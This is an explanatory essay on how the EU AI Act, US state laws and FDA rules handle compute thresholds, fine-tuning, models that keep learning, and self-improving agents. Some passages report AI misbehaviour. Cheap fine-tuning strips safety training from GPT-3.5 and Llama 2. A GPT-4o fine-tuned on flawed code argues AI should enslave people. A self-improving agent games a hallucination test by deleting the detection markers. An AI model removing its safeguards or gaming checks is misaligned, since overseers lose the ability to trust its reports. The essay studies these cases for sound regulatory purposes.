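Europe's rules also have a gap, at a smaller scale. If the original model took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another company adds 2 × 10²⁴, the total exceeds 10²⁵, but the second company has used only 22% of the original amount and so isn't a provider under the one-third test. The original provider is responsible only for its own work, though it would have had to notify the Commission if it had done the extra training itself. Because the test is only indicative, the Commission could still decide that the change was significant. It can also designate a model as posing systemic risk whatever its total compute.

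If a company deliberately split its training between two firms, with pre-training in one and reinforcement learning in the other, New York and Illinois would probably count the two as one developer, because both states define "person" to include a group of persons "acting in concert". California's definitions have no equivalent, and its rule on affiliates combines their revenue but not their computation.

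Composer 2.5's situation resembles B's. If Cursor's share of the total computation was 85%, it used between five and six times as much as Moonshot had, far more than a third. The one-third test depends only on that ratio, but applying the American laws requires knowing the total in FLOP.

### When the original figure is unknown

Developers often keep their training computation secret, so a modifier may be unable to calculate a third of it. The guidelines set a fixed threshold for modifiers who don't know the figure and can't estimate it. If the original model poses systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Otherwise it is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²².

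B's compute is about fifteen times the substitute threshold, so A's silence doesn't change B's status. It does matter to company C, which adds 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to the same model. If A has published its figure of 6 × 10²⁵, C is far below the threshold of 2 × 10²⁵. If A has published nothing and C can't work out the figure, C has passed the substitute threshold of 3.3 × 10²⁴ and becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk. A's secrecy can therefore impose a provider's obligations on C, even though C has done the same thing in both cases.

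The difference can be larger for models below the systemic-risk threshold. If the original model took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, the actual one-third threshold is 3 × 10²⁴, which is 90 times higher than the substitute. The modifier therefore has a strong incentive to estimate the original model's compute, and can often do so from the published number of weights and a guess at the number of training tokens. A regulator may then have to judge whether the guess was fair.

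### Estimates made before 2025

Pistillo and Villalobos wrote when Executive Order 14110 was still in force and, by their count, no known model had passed 10²⁶ FLOP. The order didn't specify whether fine-tuning counted toward the threshold. They feared that a developer could stop just below it and do the rest of the training as fine-tuning, but they didn't want to count every small adjustment, since one public website held more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. They proposed counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training computation.

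The 15% figure comes from a scaling law, a formula for how a model's error, or loss, falls as training computation grows. In this one, loss is proportional to C^(−0.15), where C is the computation. Random variation in the loss has a standard deviation of about 1%, so the calculation uses a fall of 2%, which chance would rarely produce. To achieve that fall, computation must grow by a factor of 0.98^(−1/0.15), or about 1.144. The 14.4% increase was rounded up to 15%.

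The calculation assumes that extra training works like more pre-training. This is reasonable for a developer that only trains on more general text, which is the evasion they had in mind. Reinforcement learning provides a different kind of training signal, and R1-Zero's improvement on competition mathematics took 3.75% extra compute, a quarter of the trigger. They acknowledged possible exceptions, citing a method that drastically improved results with 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute.

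They also recommended that regulators adjust for other savings, treating distillation as saving up to ten times the computation, and model expansion, in which developers enlarge a trained model instead of starting again, as saving between 20% and 76%. They point out that the experiments behind these figures weren't designed to measure regulatory equivalents, and the figures rest on older models.

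Lawmakers have since adopted a simpler rule for fine-tuning than Pistillo and Villalobos proposed. The American state laws and the AI Act's cumulative total both count fine-tuning compute from the first operation. For distillation, however, the Commission excluded the compute used to train the teacher model. More models are also approaching the thresholds. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations, and that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

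### Computation at use

The remaining gap concerns computation that developers and customers use after training, while the model works on an answer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computation than usual on each answer can substitute for a roughly 100-fold increase in training computation. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, well below every threshold for the most capable models, might then do some of the work of one trained with 10²⁶. For mathematics and coding, they estimate that 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more computation per answer could substitute for a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training computation.

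No threshold counts the computation used to run a model after training. *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference* argues that most recent progress has come from using more computation on each answer, which makes the omission look serious. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, agrees that for tasks a model can solve at all, extra computation at use often seems more efficient than more reinforcement learning. But it adds that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly over time, and that reinforcement learning can open up tasks that no amount of computation at use would have solved.

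If that is right, training determines which tasks a model can do, and computation during use determines how often it succeeds and at what price. A training threshold still measures something regulators need to know.

Adding the computation spent in use to the total, as Pistillo and Villalobos recommend, would be awkward. Developers don't know in advance how much computation customers will use, and a popular chatbot answering simple questions would accumulate an enormous total without becoming more dangerous. It seems better to account for this computation when testing the model. A developer could report how its model performs at the largest budget per answer it sells or, for open weights, at a budget a determined customer could afford. The European guidelines come close to this by listing a model's expected tool use and input length among the facts providers should supply if they want to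 contest a classification.

### Cheap edits

In *The Regulation of Fine-Tuning* (2025), the legal scholar Philipp Hacker and the management scholar Matthias Holweg argue against using compute alone to decide which modifiers take on duties, because an edit that uses little compute can fall below the threshold and still make a model much more dangerous. They propose combining a compute threshold with an assessment of whether the change introduces or amplifies risks.

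Experiments support their concern. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi and colleagues undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Lermen and colleagues did the same to a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights in another 2023 paper, using low-rank fine-tuning on a single chip for less than $200. Both fine-tuning runs used far less than a third of the original computation, and far less than the 15% that Pistillo and Villalobos proposed.

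The Commission's one-third figure is only indicative. The underlying question is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so an edit that uses little compute could qualify. The Commission justified the figure by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee the effects of such large modifications, which implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones, including the removal of safety training. That works well when the provider hosts the model and can screen fine-tuning requests, but badly for open weights, because the provider may predict an edit and still have no way to stop it.

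Requiring everyone who modifies a model to examine the consequences would cover edits that use little compute, but it would also reach the many people who fine-tune a model to write recipes or summarise meetings. The Commission deliberately avoided this, and it emphasises in its answers to common questions that most fine-tuning should bring no new duties. Someone who removes safeguards to commit a crime would also be unlikely to file the paperwork, so a rule against the harmful use itself matters more in that case than a documentation duty. Hacker and Holweg's test would do the most good with companies that carelessly change a model's risks and then sell it.

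Defenders of thresholds mostly accept that computation is a crude measure. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), recommend using it as an initial filter to select models for closer examination of their capabilities. Developers can estimate the figure before training begins, it costs little to check, and a threshold exempts almost all other developers from that scrutiny. The Commission likewise calls computation "an imperfect proxy" but the most suitable approach for now.

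When a compute threshold is only a first filter, catching harmless models does little damage, since a closer review can clear them. In the EU, a provider whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations may argue that it poses no systemic risk. The more serious error is missing a capable model, such as a student distilled from a large teacher. European officials can designate such a model if they find out about it. The three American definitions of a frontier model rely only on a compute threshold, so they provide no later review to correct either error.

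B's case needs a different fix. The American definitions add up the computation behind B's model correctly but leave nobody responsible for the model. Legislators could fix that without changing the threshold, for instance by treating a modifier as a frontier developer when its own training exceeds a set share of the total computation. Setting that share between the laboratory's 0.2% and B's 45% would cover B and exclude the laboratory.

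## Models that go on learning after release

Computation is easiest to count when training ends before a product goes on sale. Some systems keep adjusting their weights afterwards, after every customer, every night or while processing a single document. EU and Colorado legislators based their rules for such systems on modification. The test is whether a change takes a product beyond what was assessed before its release.

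### Online learning and forgetting

In online learning, a system updates its weights on new examples as they arrive. Suppose the taxi company keeps using its formula and updates it after every trip. The weight has settled at 3, the daytime fare per kilometre, when the company adds a night service at €4 per kilometre. The first night trip covers 2 kilometres and costs €8, but the formula predicts €6, so the update raises the weight to 3.4. Two more such trips raise it to 3.64 and then 3.78. The formula now predicts €7.57 for a 2-kilometre daytime trip, which still costs €6.

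Engineers call this catastrophic forgetting. A single weight can't store two tariffs. A large network has far more room, but the same weights serve many tasks, so an update that helps with one can damage another. Engineers limit the damage by mixing old examples in with the new ones, taking smaller steps, or letting only a few weights change. Mixing works well but requires the company to keep its old data, which may include personal data that it promised to delete.

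Online learning can also skew the data a model learns from. A lender never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so a credit model that learns from its own decisions learns mostly from the people it already favoured. If a high-risk system goes on learning after release, Article 15 of the AI Act requires its provider to reduce the risk of such feedback loops.

### Test-time training

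Test-time training changes a model's weights for the task at hand. Suppose a customer asks about a long contract. The program splits the contract into chunks and trains the model on the first one by self-supervision, having it predict each next word. This updates a small set of weights, often called fast weights, and the model reads the next chunk with the updated weights. It answers the question after the last chunk. The system can then discard the fast weights, so the next customer gets the original model.

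The attraction of updating a model's weights as it reads is speed, because attention slows a standard language model on long inputs. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) describes a model that compresses what it reads into its weights, so its time per word stays the same however much it has read. At 128,000 tokens, it ran 2.7 times faster than a model with full attention and predicted text slightly better. Its developers had trained the starting weights to respond well to such updates.

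Updating every weight would take too much computation. According to *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025), one such update on a 100,000-token input takes as much computation as generating about 120,000 tokens, because it invalidates the results the system stored while reading. The paper's method changes only the weights that determine what the model looks for in the text, which keeps the stored results usable. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) updates one matrix in each of a model's standard blocks, so developers can add the technique to an existing model without retraining it from scratch.

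*Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) calculates the fast weights with a single formula before the model starts to answer, rather than by making repeated small corrections. This should still count as "fitting" parameters under the AI Act, because statisticians have fitted straight lines to data with a single formula for two centuries.

### Models that write their own training data

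A more ambitious approach lets the model decide what to learn from. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) introduced SEAL, a method with two loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", which may list facts that follow from the passage or include settings such as the learning rate. SEAL fine-tunes the model on the self-edit, then tests it with questions about the passage, which it can no longer see. In the outer loop, the score on those questions is the reward for reinforcement learning, so the model gradually learns to write self-edits that improve its answers.

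In one test, the original model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Fine-tuning on the passage itself raised this only to 33.5%. Self-edits raised it to 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% from training on material written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. On a small, selected set of visual puzzles, the success rate was 20% with only examples in the prompt and 72.5% with self-edits.

SEAL did not solve forgetting. As the model learned from one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones fell. Each edit also took about half a minute on two high-end chips, which is a long time for a chatbot user to wait.

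SEAL's human designers wrote the template for each self-edit. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) let an 8-billion-weight model write its own. When the model could consult a record of its past templates, it came close to the best human template but did not beat it. The paper notes that a self-edit could in principle be any code, including code that changes the scaffold, but both projects allowed only training data and training settings. Agents that start whole training runs have much more freedom.

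### What is in use

Companies have used online learning for years to rank advertisements, videos and posts, updating their models on a continuous stream of clicks. In September 2025 Cursor, whose product is built on language models, described how it trains its code-completion feature on whether programmers accept its suggestions, and releases new versions several times a day. One resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Each version stays fixed while people use it, so Cursor's method sits between online learning and ordinary releases. Even so, a regulator would have only a few hours to examine a version before the next one replaced it.

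Test-time training for long texts and self-editing still appear to be at the research stage, and the models in published experiments are small. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) tested its method on models with up to 1.3 billion weights. These models could find a hidden passkey more than 90% of the time in texts eight times longer than their training texts, but they did no better than earlier designs in ordinary language modelling. Commercial chatbots that remember their customers appear to rely mainly on stored text. However, a developer could adopt test-time training without announcing it, and customers would have trouble noticing.

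### Substantial modification in the AI Act

High-risk AI systems, such as those that score people's credit, must pass a conformity assessment before they go on sale in the EU. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes this, under Article 3(23), as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A deployer or other company that makes such a change takes on the provider's duties.

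Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring system. If the supplier planned to retrain it every quarter and assessed that plan, the retraining is not a substantial modification. An unplanned change to the colour of a button isn't one either, because it doesn't affect compliance. If the supplier unexpectedly adds a new data source and the system becomes less accurate for young applicants, the system needs a new assessment.

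Other EU product laws use the same term with different conditions. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act* (2026) compares them. For machinery, the change must be unplanned and must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements, a change counts if it affects compliance with the security requirements or alters the intended purpose, and the definition has no exception for planned changes. Of the three laws, only the AI Act adds a rule for products that learn.

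Under Article 43(4), when a high-risk system continues to learn after release, changes to the system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, at the initial assessment, and described them in the technical documentation. Article 3(23) already excludes planned changes, but a provider could argue that it foresaw any change simply by writing that the system would learn. Article 43(4) makes that argument much harder, because the documentation must describe in detail the changes and the technical measures that will keep the system compliant.

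A recital of the Act describes learning after release as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". That description doesn't include weights, so a system that improves by keeping notes in a text file could qualify. The rule on modification therefore covers techniques that the Act's definition of training data leaves out. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) warns that a company might adapt a system through prompts instead of fine-tuning so that it can argue it made no substantial modification. That argument looks weak, because Article 3(23) refers to a change to an AI *system*, and a permanent instruction to the model is part of the system.

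A provider cannot specify next year's weights in advance, so it has to describe the update process and its limits. *Update Opacity* (2026) describes an allowed "update envelope" and the performance shifts the provider expects. For the credit system, the envelope could let the supplier retrain each quarter on the bank's own repayment records, bar it from adding new types of data, and allow it to release a version only if that version is at least as accurate as the declared level, both overall and for each age group.

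*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) points out that retraining involves chance, so the same recipe can produce a good model one quarter and a bad one the next. The accuracy a supplier declares therefore has to describe the recipe, and testing one finished model can't establish it. The paper proposes a card that states how often a run of the recipe misses its criteria.

*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) describes an agent for credit work that freezes the model and improves only the scaffold, choosing from a fixed library of edits under a fixed rule for accepting them. The provider can list every reachable version before release, so the changes are about as predetermined as a learning system's can be. The paper acknowledges that the design has no mechanism for monitoring bias and that its test data contained no protected characteristics, such as sex or ethnicity. A provider could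 therefore keep every change within precise, predetermined limits and still discriminate if those limits didn't cover bias.

The law also needs to settle what counts as part of the system. *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that without a defined boundary for the system's changing state, nobody can measure whether a modification is substantial. A credit system that uses test-time training changes thousands of times a day if its fast weights count as part of the system, but never if they count as part of processing an application. The answer may matter less than it seems for this technique, because the supplier designed the updates and can have them assessed, though it has to test the system with the updates switched on.

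No regulator has applied these provisions yet. Under an amendment made this year, the duties for credit scoring start on 2 December 2027. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the AI Office is preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

### Predetermined change control plans

American regulators have more experience with medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must ordinarily review a significant change to a device it has already authorised. Since December 2022, federal law has expressly allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make changes that follow the plan without a new submission.

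A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make. The modification protocol explains how it will collect data, retrain, test and release each version, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance. The impact assessment assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) lists retraining and compatibility with new scanners as acceptable changes, but says that a change that introduces new risks still needs an ordinary review. FDA guidance covers updates that software makes automatically as well as those that people release. However, *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* says that a plan isn't "blanket permission for autonomous learning".

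The manufacturer of Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, updated it under a plan authorised with the original device, according to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The manufacturer also checked that the new version was no worse than the previous one for subgroups of patients. Fibresolve is a locked device, meaning it doesn't change between releases, so this was planned retraining and not continuous learning.

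One successful update is weak evidence about plans in general. It is unclear how many devices now have a plan, or what an independent audit of the submissions would find. The most useful audit would compare each plan with the updates that followed, and check how the updated devices performed in hospitals the manufacturer hadn't chosen. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper by a society of surgeons, claims that plans bring efficiency without weakening safety. Without such an audit, this claim is plausible but unproven.

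An auditor should probably look at the whole series of updates, because the risks grow with each one. If a test wrongly passes one bad update in twenty, and a manufacturer tries 20 bad updates, each on fresh test data, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Small losses can also accumulate. If each version may be one percentage point worse than the one before, 20 updates could take sensitivity for some group of patients from 90% to 70% without breaking the rule. Fibresolve's fixed overall targets prevent this for patients as a whole, but comparing each version only with the previous one would not prevent it for a subgroup.

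### Colorado's exception

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), a general AI law, included a similar exception. It required organisations that used AI for important decisions, such as those on jobs or loans, to assess the risk of discrimination every year and within 90 days of any "intentional and substantial modification". That meant a deliberate change that created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination. A change did not count if it resulted from the system's continued learning after release, the organisation or its contractor had predetermined it in the initial impact assessment, and the technical documentation included it.

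The third condition was odd because it required the bank to predetermine the changes, and a bank that rents a credit model rarely controls how the model learns. If the supplier had planned the changes carefully but told the bank nothing, the exception would not have applied.

Colorado's original exception for systems that continue to learn never took effect. Governor Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, weeks before the original act was due to take effect, according to Morrison Foerster (2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which applies from 1 January 2027, has no such exception. One is less necessary because the bill defines a substantial modification as a deliberate change that materially alters the system's intended, documented, advertised, configured or contracted use. For example, learning from repayments every night does not in itself change what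 a credit model is used for.

Learning instead falls under a new term, "material update", which means an update or new version, including its "model parameters", that the developer knows or should know is likely to materially affect the system's outputs or performance in its intended use. The developer must notify the organisations that use the system within a reasonable time and keep changelogs for three years. Colorado has replaced a duty to reassess with a duty to inform, and made the company that controls the learning responsible for it. The older exception depended on somebody being able to describe the changes in advance, while the new rule depends only on the developer being able to recognise an important change when it happens. That is harder if the weights change slightly every night and no single night's change is important.

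### Twenty small updates

Gradual change is also a problem for a compute threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes the provider of the modified model when their training uses more than a third of the original computation. Suppose a software firm licenses a general-purpose model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and each month from January 2027 trains it further with 2 × 10²² FLOP, or 2% of the original amount. After 16 updates the firm has used 32%. The seventeenth, in May 2028, takes the total to 34%, just over a third.

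The guidelines do not state whether to add together the compute used for each update. They refer to the compute used for "the modification", in the singular, which suits a firm that wants each release judged alone. They treat everything the original provider does to a model as part of one lifecycle, but add that different considerations apply when another actor modifies it. The firm could argue that the Commission deliberately limited the rule on adding up compute to original providers.

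The better argument seems to be that successive updates should be added together. The guidelines compare the modification with "the original model", which remains the same in 2028 as in 2027, and they measure training compute as a total. They justify the test on the ground that so much additional training can be expected to change a model significantly, and twenty updates of 2% could do that about as well as one update of 40%.

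| How the updates are counted | Largest share of the original | Is the firm a provider? |
|---|---|---|
| Each update against the original model | 2% | No |
| Each update against the latest version | 2%, falling to 1.4% | No |
| All updates together against the original model | 34% in May 2028, 40% in August | Yes, from the seventeenth |

This argument depends on each update building on the last. If the firm went back to the original weights every month and trained only on that month's data, the August version would contain a single update and there would be nothing to add up, even though the firm would have used the same amount of computing.

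The same reasoning applies to test-time training, whose updates also seem to count as training compute. At six operations per weight per token, one full update of a model with 10¹² weights on a 100,000-token document takes 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so about 17 million documents would take the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the Act presumes systemic risk. But if the system discards the changes each time, each copy's updates come from only one document, so the total is as uninformative as it was for five million separate prompts. The recital that explains the count also refers to work done before deployment.

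With the 20 updates, probably only the firm would know that it had passed a third. The original developer can't see what the firm does after it downloads the weights, and the cloud company knows how many chips the firm rents but not necessarily what it uses them for. The Commission expects providers to monitor computation throughout a model's life, but the firm isn't a provider until it passes that threshold. The guidelines do tell potential providers to estimate their computation, but a compliance officer who sees 2% on each month's form would have little reason to do so.

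A firm could also miss that it had crossed the threshold even if it estimated honestly. The permitted 30% margin of error would let it put its total at 31% when the true figure was 40%.

It is also unclear when a provider's duties start. They apply to models that it places on the market, so the natural date is the release of the seventeenth version, in May 2028. But if the original model carried systemic risk, the two-week period for notifying the Commission could start earlier, because it also runs from the day the firm learns that it will meet the condition. A firm whose board approved all 20 updates in January 2027 arguably knew then, more than a year before the model had changed much.

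It is also unclear what the firm's summary of new training data would cover. If the modification is all the updates together, the summary has to cover data from January 2027, which the firm may have deleted before it had a reason to keep records. If the modification is the seventeenth update alone, the summary covers the data for an update that used 2% of the original computation and omits the data for the updates that used the other 32%. Neither result is sensible. A firm that expects to keep updating would be wise to log its data and computation from the first month, although no clear rule yet requires it to.

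Colorado's new law has a similar problem. If each of 20 updates lowers the approval rate for some group of applicants by half a percentage point, a developer might reasonably regard each update as immaterial, even though together they lower the rate by ten points.

### Purposes and limits

A rule based on an assessed range of change handles accumulation better, provided that the limits stay fixed. The credit system's twentieth version must reach the accuracy that the supplier declared before the first, regardless of how many steps or how much computation it took to get there. The supplier doesn't have to report every update to the regulator. A hospital or bank can benefit from a system that keeps up with new patients or a changing economy, and the supplier knows in advance what it may do.

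This works because people can test whether credit scoring serves its purpose. The supplier can compare predictions with repayments and count approvals by age group. Even so, fixed limits can become outdated. A test set from 2027 will contain few borrowers like those of 2032, and a system that never changes can become inaccurate as its customers change. Article 3(23) wouldn't cover that loss of accuracy, because it requires a change to the system, so monitoring after release has to detect it.

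A general-purpose model has no such list of outcomes. Its developer can check 50 tasks after every update and miss a change in a task it didn't check. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave disturbing answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. In some of those answers, it argued that AI should enslave people. A plan that allowed "retraining on customer code" and required tests of programming skill might have permitted that update.

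Developers can still set some limits for such a model, such as requiring every version to refuse the same dangerous requests as the first, or to stay below a given score on tests of hacking ability. These limits are easier to write than a description of everything the model should do. But they cover only the dangers somebody has thought of, and tests of dangerous abilities go out of date as the abilities improve.

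For general-purpose models, the AI Act mostly relies on continuing duties instead. Providers must keep their documentation up to date for as long as the model is on the market. If the model carries systemic risk, they must also assess its risks continuously, with more thorough assessments at regular intervals and before key decisions. Under the Commission's template for the public summary of training data, providers that keep training a model should update the summary every six months, or sooner after a significant change. An assistant that learned from its users every night would therefore normally need two updates a year.

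## Agents that improve themselves

SEAL's model wrote its own training material, but people had designed the loop, the template and the test. A self-improving agent has more freedom. It changes its own scaffold or weights, or builds its successor, to perform better. In practice the label covers agents that rewrite the code around a frozen model, agents that search for better algorithms, and agents that run experiments and train new models. Of these, only training a new model clearly counts as training in law, and outsiders know least about the agents that do it.

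### Rewriting the scaffold

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the rewrite will help. Practical software is far too messy for such proofs, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) replaces the proof with a test. It starts from a simple coding agent, which consists of a frozen language model and a few tools for running commands and editing files. The system then repeats four steps:

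1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those that score well and have few offspring.
2. A model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and suggests a change to the parent's design.
3. The parent edits its own code to make the change, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. It joins the archive if it can still edit code, and otherwise the system discards it.

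The archive keeps mediocre agents because a good design sometimes descends from one. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20% at the start. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The evolved agents had better tools for viewing and editing files, and code that generated several solutions and chose among them. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and $22,000 in model usage fees. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved scaffold solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original one.

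In a separate test, the researchers scored agents on whether they stopped making up results for tools they had never run. One agent got a high score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect made-up results.

The agent could not change the archive or the rule for choosing parents. Later systems loosen that restriction or improve the search. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, in which the procedure for making modifications can itself be modified. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which scores a parent by its descendants' performance, and Live-SWE-agent, which rewrites its tools during a task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) reuses the records of earlier attempts to base each rewrite on more evidence without extra test runs.

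*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) writes such an agent as a pair, with θ for the weights and Σ for the scaffold:

A(t) = (θ, Σ(t))

Only the scaffold, Σ, has a time index, because the weights never change. The scaffold is a repository of source code, so a person can read each change before the new version runs. The paper adds that reading the code doesn't establish how capable the new version will be.

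It is unclear how far agents can improve themselves. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, 2026) proposes that an agent's gains shrink if it can only choose from the same range of changes, and that rewriting the scaffold can widen that range while the model stays frozen. On this view, rules based only on whether the weights have changed would miss this kind of improvement. The evidence so far is thin. Across 401 real development sessions, the amount of code changed fell from one commit to the next, but programmers showed the same pattern before AI tools existed.

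### Finding better algorithms

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, improves programs other than itself. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. A person supplies instructions, an initial program and an evaluator, which is code that scores candidate programs. The system samples earlier programs from a database, a language model proposes changes to them, and the evaluator runs and scores the results. The best correct programs go back into the database for later rounds. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) notes that all of this happens at inference time, without any training on the problem.

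Matrix multiplication is the operation that dominates the training of language models. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve matched the best known method for 38 of the 54 matrix sizes tested and beat it for 14. It multiplied 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, down from the previous record of 49.

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on AlphaEvolve also reports that the system found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, which made one component of Gemini's training 23% faster and shortened the whole run by 1%. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models, so it had slightly sped up the training of its own successors.

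The amount of computation varies with the problem. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), each candidate program ran for about five hours on a single chip. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, that is 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so a thousand candidates would use less than 1% of the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Training a successor

An agent that builds a successor would run a longer loop. It would pick a question, such as whether filtering the training data differently would help, then write the data or the code, train a small model, measure the result, and keep or drop the change. The changes it keeps would go into the training recipe for the next large model, which would then take over as the agent.

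No company has reported closing this loop. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, describes agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents, but it treats agents that build and train models by themselves as a future development. It reports that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. The amount of code doesn't measure research progress, and an engineer with an agent may produce longer code for the same result. Kwa (2026), of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated that the increase implies at least a doubling of a researcher's effective output if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with this conclusion.

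### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence about AI-driven research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff had access to Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed Anthropic employees. They estimated that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

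The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

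*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports several of METR's caveats. The acceleration may be limited to tasks that a program or a model can grade, and Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent figures look better. METR found no bottleneck to progress, but understood that AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training.

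Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable concern, but the redactions leave the public with an index whose result depends heavily on the method of analysis, and readers have to take METR's word that the hidden evidence is stronger.

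Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what doubling the pace would mean for researchers. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her model multiplies training computation by the efficiency of the algorithms. Suppose each had been tripling every year, so their product grew ninefold. At double the pace, the product would grow 81-fold in a year, as much as it previously grew in two. If training computation still only tripled, efficiency would have to grow 27-fold, which is three times as fast as before on a logarithmic scale. Cotra's own estimate is 2.5 to 3 times, and she uses a range of 2 to 3 in her later calculations.

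Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, discoveries grow with the square root of labour, so finding them two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings her estimate to about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelvefold. The estimate is sensitive to the assumption of equal shares. If labour counted for two thirds, the range of four to nine would fall to roughly three to five.

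METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. If so, a compute threshold would not detect it. A developer whose algorithms became twice as efficient could use 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model that used to require 10²⁶, and would then fall below the American thresholds.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's voluntary safety policy has a trigger that doesn't depend on training. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the policy's threshold for automated research. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is an observed or expected doubling of the pace of progress. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so a doubling that came only from more staff or chips would not count. The trend must also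 seem likely to bring still greater acceleration if it continues.

In its prospectus of 26 October, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it admitted that this had already happened once, and said that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". The day before, it had stated in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's overall trend.

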